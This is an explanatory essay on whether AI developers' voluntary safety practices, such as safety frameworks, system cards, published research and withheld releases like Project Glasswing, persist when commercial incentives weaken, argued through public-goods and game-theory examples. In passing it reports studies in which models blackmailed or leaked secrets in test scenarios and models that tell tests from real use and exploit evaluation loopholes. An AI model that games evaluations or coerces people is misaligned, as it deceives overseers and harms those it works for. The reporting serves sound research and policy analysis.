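# Do the public safety benefits of AI developers' voluntary practices last when private incentives change?

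## What does it mean for a company's private choice to produce a public safety benefit?

AI developers do a good deal of safety work that no law requires. They test new models for dangerous abilities, refuse some requests, guard their systems against theft, publish research and occasionally hold a product back. This work takes time and money, and companies do it at least partly for their own reasons. Much of the benefit goes to others, including rivals who copy a published method, users who never read a safety report and people who have never used the product. Economists have studied the same arrangement in lighthouses and radio stations. The question is whether the public can still count on these benefits when the companies' reasons change.

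The companies at issue are mainly frontier developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train some of the world's most capable models. Many publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. They usually also publish a system card with each new model, which reports its safety test results and safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It found that most such risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

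### Spillovers, public goods and club goods

A private incentive is anything that makes a practice worthwhile for the developer itself. If a bank chooses one model over another because it leaks less customer data, the sale gives the developer a private incentive to reduce leaks.

A spillover is a benefit or harm to people who neither made nor paid for the choice that caused it. Economists call it an externality, and their standard example is the beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard. When a developer trains its model to refuse to write fraudulent emails, the people who would have received those emails benefit, and most of them are not the developer's customers.

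Some spillovers come from public goods. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. A published method for catching models that deceive their testers is a public good because any developer can use it, including one that paid nothing towards it, and one developer's use doesn't reduce what is available to the rest. Members can also share a club good without using it up, but they can exclude outsiders. For example, a few developers might use a private channel to warn one another about new ways of tricking models, and a start-up outside the group would not receive those warnings.

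Whether a good is public can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* notes that radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid. Access to safety knowledge can change too, but it depends mostly on company policy. A technique that was a trade secret becomes a public good when its developer decides to publish it. The public can therefore lose a benefit if a company stops sharing its safety work, even if the work itself continues.

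### Why firms supply too little

A firm cannot charge for a benefit that people will receive whether or not they pay, so it bears the whole cost of producing it and gets only part of the gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a worked example with two neighbours and a radio station, and its numbers apply equally well to two AI developers and a testing tool that both could use.

Suppose a safety tool is worth 100 to each of two developers and costs 150 to build. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, it loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero. Each developer therefore does better by not paying, whatever the other does. If the other pays, it gets 100 instead of 25, and if the other doesn't, it gets zero instead of losing 50. So neither pays, and the tool they both wanted isn't built. This is the free-rider problem in the form of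 a prisoner's dilemma. The two developers at least have a say in whether the tool is built, while most of the people it would protect have none.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two ways of contributing to a common good, which are giving up resources and restricting one's own behaviour, as a country does when it limits pollution. An AI developer can contribute in the first way by funding a shared tool, or in the second by delaying a profitable model for safety reasons, though a rival may then make the sales it forgoes.

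People contribute more to public goods than the theory predicts. In the usual experiment, students each receive some money and decide privately how much to put into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. The selfish choice is to put in nothing. Contributions typically start at 40% to 60% of the amount that would be best for the group, then decline as the game repeats, though never to zero. Students playing for a few euros are weak evidence of how companies with billions at stake will behave, but the decline suggests that voluntary practices may also weaken if a developer must pay for them again with each new model.

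Firms can also tie a public good to something they can sell. Any passing ship could use the light of a British lighthouse, but ships had to come into port, where the dues they were charged often paid for the light. AI safety mostly reaches the public this way, through testing that is bundled with the models customers buy. The encyclopedia's example of a shopping centre shows the weakness of this arrangement. The centre offers free parking and recovers the cost from what shoppers spend. A competitor then opens next door without a car park, lets its customers use the centre's, and charges lower prices. A developer that pays for testing can be undercut in the same way by one that does not. The centre's owner could have prevented this by buying the land next door first, but an AI developer has little prospect of buying out a competitor like Google.

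### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) applies this reasoning globally. It compares safe AI to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease, because one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's and no country can be excluded. Companies and states can each wait for others to provide it, so the total effort falls short of what would be best for all.

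The paper distinguishes safe AI from the resources needed to produce it. Everyone may benefit from safe AI, but computing power, research money and specialist staff are scarce, and whoever has them can keep others from using them. Knowledge from safety research spreads more easily, but this part of the argument depends on the field's habit of publishing openly, which a company can abandon.

Blomquist and colleagues also ask how individual efforts add up. Some benefits need one breakthrough, such as a better way of proving mathematically that a system will behave as specified. Some depend on everybody's combined effort, and some on whoever does least. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the long-run effects of AI, had earlier applied a similar scheme by the economist Scott Barrett, which also includes benefits that last only as long as everyone refrains from something, such as testing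 nuclear weapons. The AI Impacts essay was about governments, but the scheme also helps in judging how much damage a company does when it loses its motive to contribute. A developer that has already published a breakthrough does little damage this way, but if the benefit depends on mutual restraint, a single defector may undo what all the others are doing.

Calling safety a global responsibility may not help, because it may take pressure off the few companies and governments that could improve it. Developing countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to their progress, and companies may invest less in research if they expect to share every advance. Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. A better method for interpreting a model's internal workings helps the people who oversee it, but it may also help engineers build a riskier model.

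How closely safety work is tied to capability affects whether its public benefits last. Blomquist and colleagues list shutdown mechanisms, monitoring tools and incident procedures as work separate from capability, while improvements in reliability are bound up with it. Developers will keep paying for reliability because it sells, but few customers choose a model for its shutdown mechanism. If that is right, the safety work with the steadiest private backing is also the most awkward to share, and the work that is most clearly a public good has the least commercial support. However, the paper is conceptual and does not test how companies behave.

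### What the developer gets out of it

Suppose a safety test costs a developer 10. It makes customers trust the model more, which is worth 12 to the developer, and it spares outsiders harm worth 100. The developer runs the test because it comes out 2 ahead, and society as a whole is better off by 102.

If the value of the trust falls to 8, the developer would lose 2 by testing, so it stops, although the test would still have left society 98 better off. The developer would have made the same choices if the public benefit had been 1 or 10,000 instead of 100, running the test when trust was worth 12 and dropping it when trust was worth 8.

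A rise in cost has the same effect as a fall in trust. If tighter competition makes a month's delay more costly and raises the cost of the test from 10 to 14, the developer drops the test even though the trust it earns is still worth 12. The shortfall can also be tiny compared with what is at stake. If trust is worth 8 and the test costs 10, a subsidy or a fine worth slightly more than 2 would bring the test back. Persistence means that a practice, or its benefit, continues after the private incentive behind it has weakened. This can happen without any goodwill, since a test that earned 30 could lose half its return and still earn more than it costs.

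In practice the 12 comes from several motives. A prospectus can reveal them, because a company that sells shares must warn investors about what could hurt it. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave about 94 of some 300 pages to such warnings when it filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. The omission is unsurprising in a document meant for investors, but it closely matches the division between private incentive, which depends on risks to the company, and spillover, which is the benefit to everyone else.

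Customers and reputation are the most obvious motives. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that the company warned investors the resulting dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. A company that expects such reactions has a reason to care how safe it looks, although this dispute began with a limit Anthropic set on its own product. The customer motive weakens when buyers cannot tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one, or when a rival's model is so much better that they stop asking about testing. The reputational motive weakens as public attention moves on, or when competitors abandon the same practice, because then no company stands out for lacking it.

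Researchers who care about safety have influence over a developer because they can leave and their skills are scarce. That influence weakens as they become easier to replace. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. If this continues, a resignation may harm a developer less than it used to.

AI developers have a commercial reason to keep their model weights secret. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. Preventing their theft protects the developer's investment and also keeps the model from criminals who would remove its safeguards. The commercial reason weakens once the model is out of date or free alternatives match it, but the danger from a stolen copy may decline more slowly.

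Liability, the prospect of having to pay for harm, gives a developer a reason to test before anyone gets hurt. This incentive weakens if courts or legislatures limit what victims can claim. It is already weak for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Anthropic warned that even the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

A developer may also adopt a practice to shape an upcoming regulation or persuade lawmakers that none is needed. This motive weakens when regulation becomes less likely. It disappears once a law passes, though a legal duty may then replace it.

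Conviction is the hardest motive to assess from outside. Some founders and employees believe that AI could be catastrophic and will make sacrifices to reduce the risk. Economists can count this as a private incentive, on the view that people get satisfaction from giving. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. Conviction weakens as a motive when the people who hold it leave, lose control, or change their minds about what they should do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely through a special share, and thinks the company is understating to investors its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

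A company usually has several of these motives at once, so a practice can continue after one of them disappears. An outsider who sees the practice continue cannot easily tell which motives are sustaining it.

### Promise, practice and benefit

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model, before release, for the ability to help make biological weapons. To put that promise into practice, staff must run the tests with enough time and computing power to do them properly, and act on the results. The public benefit is a lower chance that somebody uses the model to make such a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

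A company can keep a promise to test in its framework while giving testers two days instead of two weeks. It may also delete the promise but continue testing because large customers insist.

A practice can also continue while its benefit shrinks. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Anthropic similarly warned investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned (roughly, whether they pursue the aims their makers intend) "may decline". This can happen even if private incentives stay as strong and the developer spends as much on testing as before.

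A benefit can outlast the practice that produced it. If a company publishes a testing tool and later disbands the team that wrote it, other developers can keep using the tool, at least until it no longer works well on newer models.

The promise, the practice and the benefit each require different evidence. Anyone can compare two versions of a safety framework and see whether the promise has changed. Outsiders can learn about the practice only from system cards, independent evaluators or employees who are willing to talk. The benefit is the hardest to observe, because it consists largely of harms that did not occur.

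## Which safety practices benefit people outside the company?

Safety work reaches people outside an AI developer in several forms. A paper or a downloadable test is a released output, which the developer has already paid for and cannot easily take back because other people have copies. Testing and reporting are recurring practices, which the developer must pay for again with each new model. Restraint means giving up profit for safety, for example by withholding a model that customers would pay to use.

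If a company's incentive for safety weakens, some practices should last longer than others. Keeping an old paper public costs almost nothing, so the paper stays available even if the company loses interest in its subject. Others can keep using a published method even if the company later takes the paper down. Testing is less secure because the company decides whether to test each new model and can cut testing when it no longer benefits. Restraint, such as withholding a model, is the most likely to end because the developer gives up revenue, and the amount rises with demand. If the developer later releases the model, it has only delayed the risk. A rival can also end the benefit by releasing a similar model.

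| Practice | Who gains | Can the developer exclude outsiders? | What the developer gets | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published research and free tests | Rivals, academics, independent testers | Not after publication | Reputation, recruits, sometimes a better product | Released output |
| Safety frameworks | Rivals and lawmakers who copy them; the public, if the company follows them | Not from the text | Reputation, influence over regulation | Released text, recurring work and some promises of restraint |
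| System cards and incident reports | Customers, researchers, governments, other developers | Only by not publishing | Customers' trust | Recurring practice |
| Outside testing before release | Governments, buyers, the public | Yes, by refusing access | Credibility, specialist skills | Recurring practice |
| Restricted release | Selected users, and everyone who relies on what they repair | Yes from the model, no from public repairs | Reputation, less risk of blame, future customers | Restraint |

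### Published research and free tests

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 concerned training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. Another 19 concerned interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model. None addressed the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another or how to control a model that may be working against its developer.

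Human feedback, the most popular topic, is also commercially useful. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users and more useful to them, so a developer has reason to study it even if it isn't worried about catastrophes. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little future incentive to study interactions between AI systems, designs that are safe from the start, or small models built to misbehave so that researchers can test remedies on them. Their counts are more than two years old. They also leave out unpublished work, so they are better evidence of what the companies published than of what they studied.

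Safety tests that a developer releases for free can help people who have no connection with it. Anthropic published a set of fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Five independent researchers ran such scenarios on other companies' models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Someone choosing between those two models could learn from a test that neither company had paid for.

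Published tests remain available to everyone, but they become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the evidence on the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Many of the tests first used to compare it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could barely distinguish the two models because both scored close to the maximum, but newer, harder tests showed a large gap. The public therefore needs new research as well as what has already been published, and companies can stop publishing. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons a company might not publish: a rival could use the results, an attacker could learn how to defeat a safeguard, or nobody may want to spend the time writing a paper.

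A developer can also pay outsiders to do the research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, records that OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute created for independent alignment research. Once OpenAI has paid, the work no longer depends on the company's priorities, but $7.5 million is a small sum in an industry where training one model can cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

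### Why companies underinvest in safety research

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that companies do too little safety research because the cost is upfront and largely fixed, and because rivals can copy the results.

Suppose a new method costs 40 to develop, however many customers it protects, and is worth 1 per customer to the company that serves them. A single developer with 100 customers would gain 60 by developing it. If four developers have 25 customers each, none will pay 40 for a return of 25, although the method would be worth 100 across the four. A developer with 50 customers could still gain 10 by paying. But if rivals can copy the method, having it first wins no customers from them, and the developer would do better to wait for someone else to pay.

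Trout suspects the shortfall is worst in exploratory work, such as designing AI systems with mathematically provable safety guarantees. Companies get a clearer return from small improvements to established methods, such as training on human feedback, which they have refined extensively.

The argument is mostly theoretical. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, acknowledges that studies disagree about whether competition reduces spending on pollution control. The more direct evidence is a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted AI safety research to have higher priority, but that measures what researchers want, and researchers in most fields would like more research on their subject. The theory predicts too little research rather than none, and the 80 papers show that companies do publish some work that rivals can use, perhaps because a good reputation attracts staff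 and customers.

Rivals gain from a developer's careful conduct as well as from its papers. If one company causes a serious accident, Trout expects customers and governments to turn against the whole industry, as they did against nuclear power after Three Mile Island. A careless company can therefore benefit from a shared reputation that its competitors have worked to protect.

### How safety frameworks spread

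METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own, and four more joined later. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), eleven other developers had adopted frameworks by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

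Companies that wrote their frameworks later could adopt the basic scheme without inventing it, but they did not all copy the same parts. All twelve frameworks include safeguards on released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, which also protects trade secrets. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven commit the company to testing that brings out a model's full abilities. The more expensive commitments seem to have spread less, but the pattern is rough because securing weights is also expensive.

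The risks covered also changed as more companies wrote frameworks. Anthropic's framework covers catastrophic risks such as weapons of mass destruction. The framework from Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Those harms are real, but counting all twelve frameworks overstates how many companies made comparable promises about catastrophe.

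Imitation of Anthropic was only part of the reason other developers published frameworks. Governments helped bring about the Seoul pledge, and the Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Without those pressures, fewer developers might have followed Anthropic. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still had no published framework in mid-2026.

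If Anthropic abandoned its safety framework, the other eleven frameworks would still exist, and any company could still copy Anthropic's old text. But a company can stop carrying out the expensive parts of its framework while continuing to publish the document.

### Reports and outside testing

System cards can be useful to people the developer didn't have in mind. Epoch AI compared models' hacking skills by combining about fifteen tests, taking many of the scores from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published about their own models. One of the tests, made by the security company Irregular, requires a model to carry out a complete attack. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero. No single developer could have supplied this comparison, and each company's report became more useful because the others published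 theirs.

If one developer stops reporting its figures, its rivals' figures become less useful, and customers find it harder to notice which developers are falling behind. Incident reports can also help other developers. OpenAI regularly describes malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted, which can alert others to the same tactics even if they publish no warnings of their own.

Outside testing provides an assessment of a model that is independent of its developer. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement over earlier models in multi-step simulated attacks. Anyone can read that result, but the institute could obtain it only because it had access to a model that was not on general sale. A developer that no longer wants independent testing can refuse access to its next model, unless a law or contract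 requires that access.

A few companies now supply most of this information. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, reviewers gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, while the other six companies got a D+ or lower. Four of the nine failed on risk assessment, which covers internal and outside testing. These grades are averaged expert opinions, but they suggest that the public would lose a lot of information if even one of the three leaders stopped sharing it.

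### Project Glasswing: a club with public benefits

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

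Access to the model was close to a club good, but not fully one because computing capacity and free usage are limited. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that major companies and governments were clamouring for access. In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its security requirements. In October, it moved the members into a wider programme with three levels of access.

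Many of the repairs, by contrast, were public goods. The model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The maintainers fixed it, and everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never heard of Glasswing. A company outside Glasswing with its own private software gained much less, because nobody had used the model to search its code.

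Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's first fifty or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The figure does not show how many were fixed, and Anthropic wrote that checking, disclosing and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck.

Anthropic also stood to gain. The partners would pay for the model once the free usage ran out, and having warned governments helps a company that wants to influence policy. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's review largely rejected that suspicion for the model's skill at exploiting flaws, but left it open for another skill. On tests that mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

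Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

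A lead of seven months also limits what withholding the model could achieve. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. On 2 June it wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for general release of such abilities, but later that month it released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public. On 26 June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interpreted a new warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as a sign that they no longer thought these abilities could be confined to benign users. The delay gave defenders a head start, and the repairs they made will outlast it, but defenders will need a new effort for each new model that can find flaws the last one missed.

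### When safety research does harm

Safety research can have harmful spillovers. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that methods for making a model avoid dangerous outputs can also make it avoid whatever a censor dislikes. Publishing the methods helps both censors and people trying to make models safer, and the developer cannot take them back from either group. The paper still opposes halting alignment research, because models without safeguards would make it easier for criminals to hurt people and because the stakes rise as AI systems act with less supervision.

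A more contentious criticism is that safety research has sped up the race to build powerful AI. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as commercially valuable regardless of any concern about catastrophe. Companies can sell better-behaved models and use the revenue to build more capable ones.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, argued that it had little effect on companies' profits, that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would soon have done the same work. He also thought that holding back such improvements could lead to a more abrupt jump later, when people discovered what existing models could do. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replied that the downsides of this reasoning are much greater than they appear, and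 that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify advancing AI capabilities.

If others would soon have done the research on training with human feedback anyway, it did little to speed up the race, but doing it early also did less for safety than its supporters say. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, suggests that the method mattered commercially, though ChatGPT was also free and unusually easy to use. Estimates of the research's effect are largely guesswork because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

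Researchers can measure whether safety scores rise with general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of a few dozen models a capability score based on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then checked how closely the models' ranking on safety tests matched it. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, which are meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on such a test and advertise the result as progress in safety.

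Safety is less closely tied to capability in tests of how models behave when they have a chance to do harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and general ability, which it measured by Chatbot Arena ranking. Ren and colleagues had treated that same ranking as a test of alignment, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as safety. More capable models tend to please users more, but they are apparently little more likely to refuse to misuse a dangerous tool.

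Wang and colleagues found that the link between a model's knowledge and its safety also depends on which models are in the sample. Among 21 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the more knowledgeable ones were more likely to blackmail or leak information, with a correlation of -0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. With 40 models, the correlation shrank to -0.16, but the researchers could not tell from the data whether the change was real. They also found that one widely available safety test is defective, because a program that labels everything "unsafe" would outscore five of 21 real models on it. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on who had made them. The study cannot show why, but differences in developers' safety work are an obvious possible explanation. If so, customers who pay for a more capable model are not necessarily paying for a safer one, and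 a developer could keep improving its product while its safety work declined.

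## What does economic theory predict when the private motive weakens?

Economists have modelled companies that produce a public good because some customers will pay for it, and researchers have built similar models of AI developers racing one another. In nearly all of these models, a voluntary practice shrinks or ends when the reward for it falls. The models differ on how suddenly this happens and on whether a weak law helps.

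### When customers pay for the public good

Besley and Ghatak (2007), in *Retailing public goods*, describe a competitive market with two kinds of customer. Neutral customers want only the product. Caring customers also value a public good that a firm can produce alongside it, such as cleaner manufacturing, and they benefit from the total amount no matter who pays for it. In their model, some firms sell a basic version at cost, and others sell an ethical version whose higher price exactly covers the cost of the public good. Firms that care only about profit can therefore keep producing the public good, even with free entry.

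Caring customers pay for the public good until one more unit is worth only its cost to any one of them. In symbols, f′(G) = α, where G is the total amount, f′(G) is the value of another unit to one caring customer and α is its cost. Suppose a unit costs 10, and the value of another unit to each caring customer starts at 20 and falls by 1 with each unit already provided. The market then provides 10 units. If there are five caring customers, another unit would be worth nearly 50 to them together, but none of them will pay 10 for it alone. The best amount for the five would be 18 units. The same shortfall would arise if they donated to a charity instead.

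If each customer cares less, so that the value starts at 15 instead of 20, provision drops from 10 units to 5. If the value starts below 10, provision stops. But if three of the five caring customers stop caring, the market still provides 10 units, because the other two pay for five units each instead of two.

That last result is hard to believe, because the model puts no limit on what the remaining customers can afford, and real customers would probably balk at paying 50 extra instead of 20. Besley and Ghatak also consider customers who get some satisfaction from their own contribution, which economists call a warm glow. With that change, their equations imply that the total falls as caring customers leave, because the others make up only part of the loss.

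The reward may also be smaller than companies think. Besley and Ghatak cite British data from 2005 in which 83% of consumers intended to act ethically regularly, but only about 5% consistently bought that way. A developer that relies on surveys about AI safety could likewise overestimate the reward and drop a practice once it sees the sales figures.

Competition can lead firms to do less of a voluntary practice even if customers care about it as much as before. In *Selling to Socially Responsible Consumers*, Bagnoli and Watts (2003) model firms that tie a public good to the sale of their products, and find that these firms provide less of the good as the market becomes more competitive. In many cases they provide too little, though under some conditions too much. Firms also favour the public goods that customers most value taking part in. For AI developers, this would mean spending more on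 safety features that customers can feel good about and less on obscure work like incident procedures.

Government action can displace private effort. In Besley and Ghatak's model, if the government supplies 4 of the 10 units of a public good that firms would otherwise provide, firms cut their own contribution to 6. A weak legal minimum has a similar effect. Suppose there are five caring and five neutral customers, and the law requires half a unit of the public good with every product. Neutral customers now pay for 2.5 units, so firms serving the caring customers cut back from 10 units to 7.5, and the total doesn't change. It rises only when the law requires more than one unit per product. The model also implies that firms would fill the gap if the government withdrew, but this is less reassuring for AI safety because it assumes that public and private contributions are interchangeable. A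 government institute that tests AI models cannot easily replace the work a developer does while training them, nor can the developer easily replace the institute's work.

### Stopping quietly

In the model so far, customers know what they are paying for. But an AI developer's customers can't easily see whether it has halved its testing time. Besley and Ghatak also consider a firm that can charge the higher price without doing the work. Customers find out with some probability in each period, and once they do, they never pay the premium again.

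Suppose a practice costs a developer 10 a period and earns it a trust premium of 15, meaning extra revenue from customers who believe in the practice. The developer values a unit of profit next period at 0.9 today (a discount factor of 0.9). If it continues the practice, it makes 5 every period, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 today. If it quietly stops, it makes the full 15 every period until someone notices. With a 50% chance of detection each period, stopping is worth 15/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 27.3, so the developer is better off continuing.

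Let c be the cost of the practice and p the premium, both per period. Let q be the chance per period that stopping is detected, and d the discount factor. The developer continues the practice if (p − c)/(1 − d) is at least p/(1 − d(1 − q)).

| Premium | Chance of detection | Discount factor | Value of continuing | Value of quietly stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 0.9 | 50 | 27.3 | Continue |
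| 11 | 50% | 0.9 | 10 | 20 | Stop |
| 15 | 10% | 0.9 | 50 | 78.9 | Stop |
| 15 | 50% | 0.7 | 16.7 | 23.1 | Stop |

When the premium falls to 11, the developer stops even though the practice still earns more than it costs. Rearranging the condition gives a minimum premium of c(1 − d + dq)/(dq), about 12.2 here. The developer in the earlier example, whose test cost 10 and earned 12 in trust, would therefore drop the test if customers had only an even chance of noticing each period.

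The gap between 10 and 12.2 is profit that the developer would lose by cheating. A price war that pushes the premium down to the cost of the practice removes both that profit and the developer's reason to be honest.

A developer can also drop a practice because outsiders stop checking. At a premium of 15, the developer continues only if the chance of detection is at least about 22% per period. If independent evaluators lose access or journalists move on to other subjects, the chance may fall below that even though customers would still pay just as much. A company can guard against the temptation to drop the practice by inviting outsiders to inspect it. Besley and Ghatak expect firms to do so only where something like a patent or a strong brand keeps new competitors from eroding the profits from honesty.

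Impatience has the same effect as poor detection. A developer puts less weight on future profits if it expects this year's winner to take most of the market, or if it is running out of money. With a discount factor of 0.7, it stops at a premium of 15, even though its customers and inspectors have not changed.

The example implies that visible practices should last longer than hidden ones. If customers would see immediately that a developer had stopped a practice, the developer would lose the premium at once, so it would continue for any premium above 10. If it could hide the change, it would continue only for a premium of 12.2 or more. We would therefore expect a company under pressure to keep publishing its safety framework for longer than it keeps paying for thorough tests.

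Besley and Ghatak find that non-profit organisations are less tempted to cheat, because managers cannot simply keep what they save. If a manager could keep only half of the savings, the premium needed in the example would fall from 12.2 to about 11.1. This advantage depends on the organisation's rules preventing the manager from benefiting in other ways, such as through a higher salary.

Customers in the reputation model punish a firm more harshly than real customers do. Real customers may forgive a company after a year, or have no more careful rival to switch to, and either would make stopping the practice more attractive. The model also omits lawsuits and resignations, which would make stopping less attractive. And it treats the practice as all or nothing, whereas a developer could cut its testing by a fifth and hope that nobody notices.

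### Safeguards that already exist

A safeguard costs less to keep than to build, because the developer can't recover the money spent building it, which economists call a sunk cost. Suppose a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons costs 60 to build and 3 a period to run, and is worth 10 a period to the developer in customers' trust. With a discount factor of 0.9, the net benefit of 7 a period is worth 70 today, which is more than the 60 needed to build the filter, so the developer builds it.

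If the value of that trust later falls to 5 a period, the filter nets only 2 a period, worth 20 today. That is too little to justify building a new filter, but the developer still gains by running the one it has. The same holds for any value between 3 and 9. Below 3, the developer would switch the filter off.

Existing safeguards should therefore last longer than promises to build new ones. A company whose motive has weakened may look unchanged for some time because the safeguards it has already built are still running. The difference appears only when it has to decide whether to build another.

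Sunk costs protect voluntary practices less in AI than in, say, a factory that has installed a scrubber on its chimney. A filter made for one model may fail on the next, so the developer must pay part of the building cost again every few months. Running costs can also rise. A filter uses computing power that could serve customers, and it turns away some legitimate customers, which costs more as the product becomes more popular. Sunk costs protect testing less than they protect filters, because little apart from software and trained staff carries over to the next model, and they don't protect restraint at all.

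### Racing against a rival

A developer's reward for safety also depends on what its rivals do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition between AI companies can become a race to the bottom. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals can expect to finish further behind, so they cut their testing too. They all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with riskier systems.

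Askell and colleagues ask why this doesn't happen in every industry, since drug companies also gain from being early. Their most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers already penalize drug companies for unsafe products. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI, partly because customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is.

One analysis treats the problem as a game in which each of two companies is either careful or careless. In an invented example, each company gets 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 2 and the careless one gets 12. Each company therefore gets more by being careless, whatever the other does.

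Now suppose customers punish a company that is careless while its rival is careful, so that it gets 9 instead of 12. A company then does best by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. But if customers lose interest and the punishment shrinks from 3 to 1, a company again does better by being careless, whatever its rival does. A modest fall in customers' disapproval can therefore end cooperation even between companies that trust each other completely.

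Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely:

- Each company is confident that the other will be careful.
- Both gain a lot if both are careful.
- A company loses little if it is careful and its rival isn't.
- A company gains little by exploiting a careful rival.
- Both lose a lot if both are careless.

In the numerical example with a punishment of 3, raising the payoff of a company that is careful alone from 2 to 3 lowers the confidence it needs in its rival from two in three to one in two. A close race raises the confidence needed, because cutting corners is then more likely to decide who wins. A company that visibly loses confidence in its rival can also give the rival a reason to lose confidence in return.

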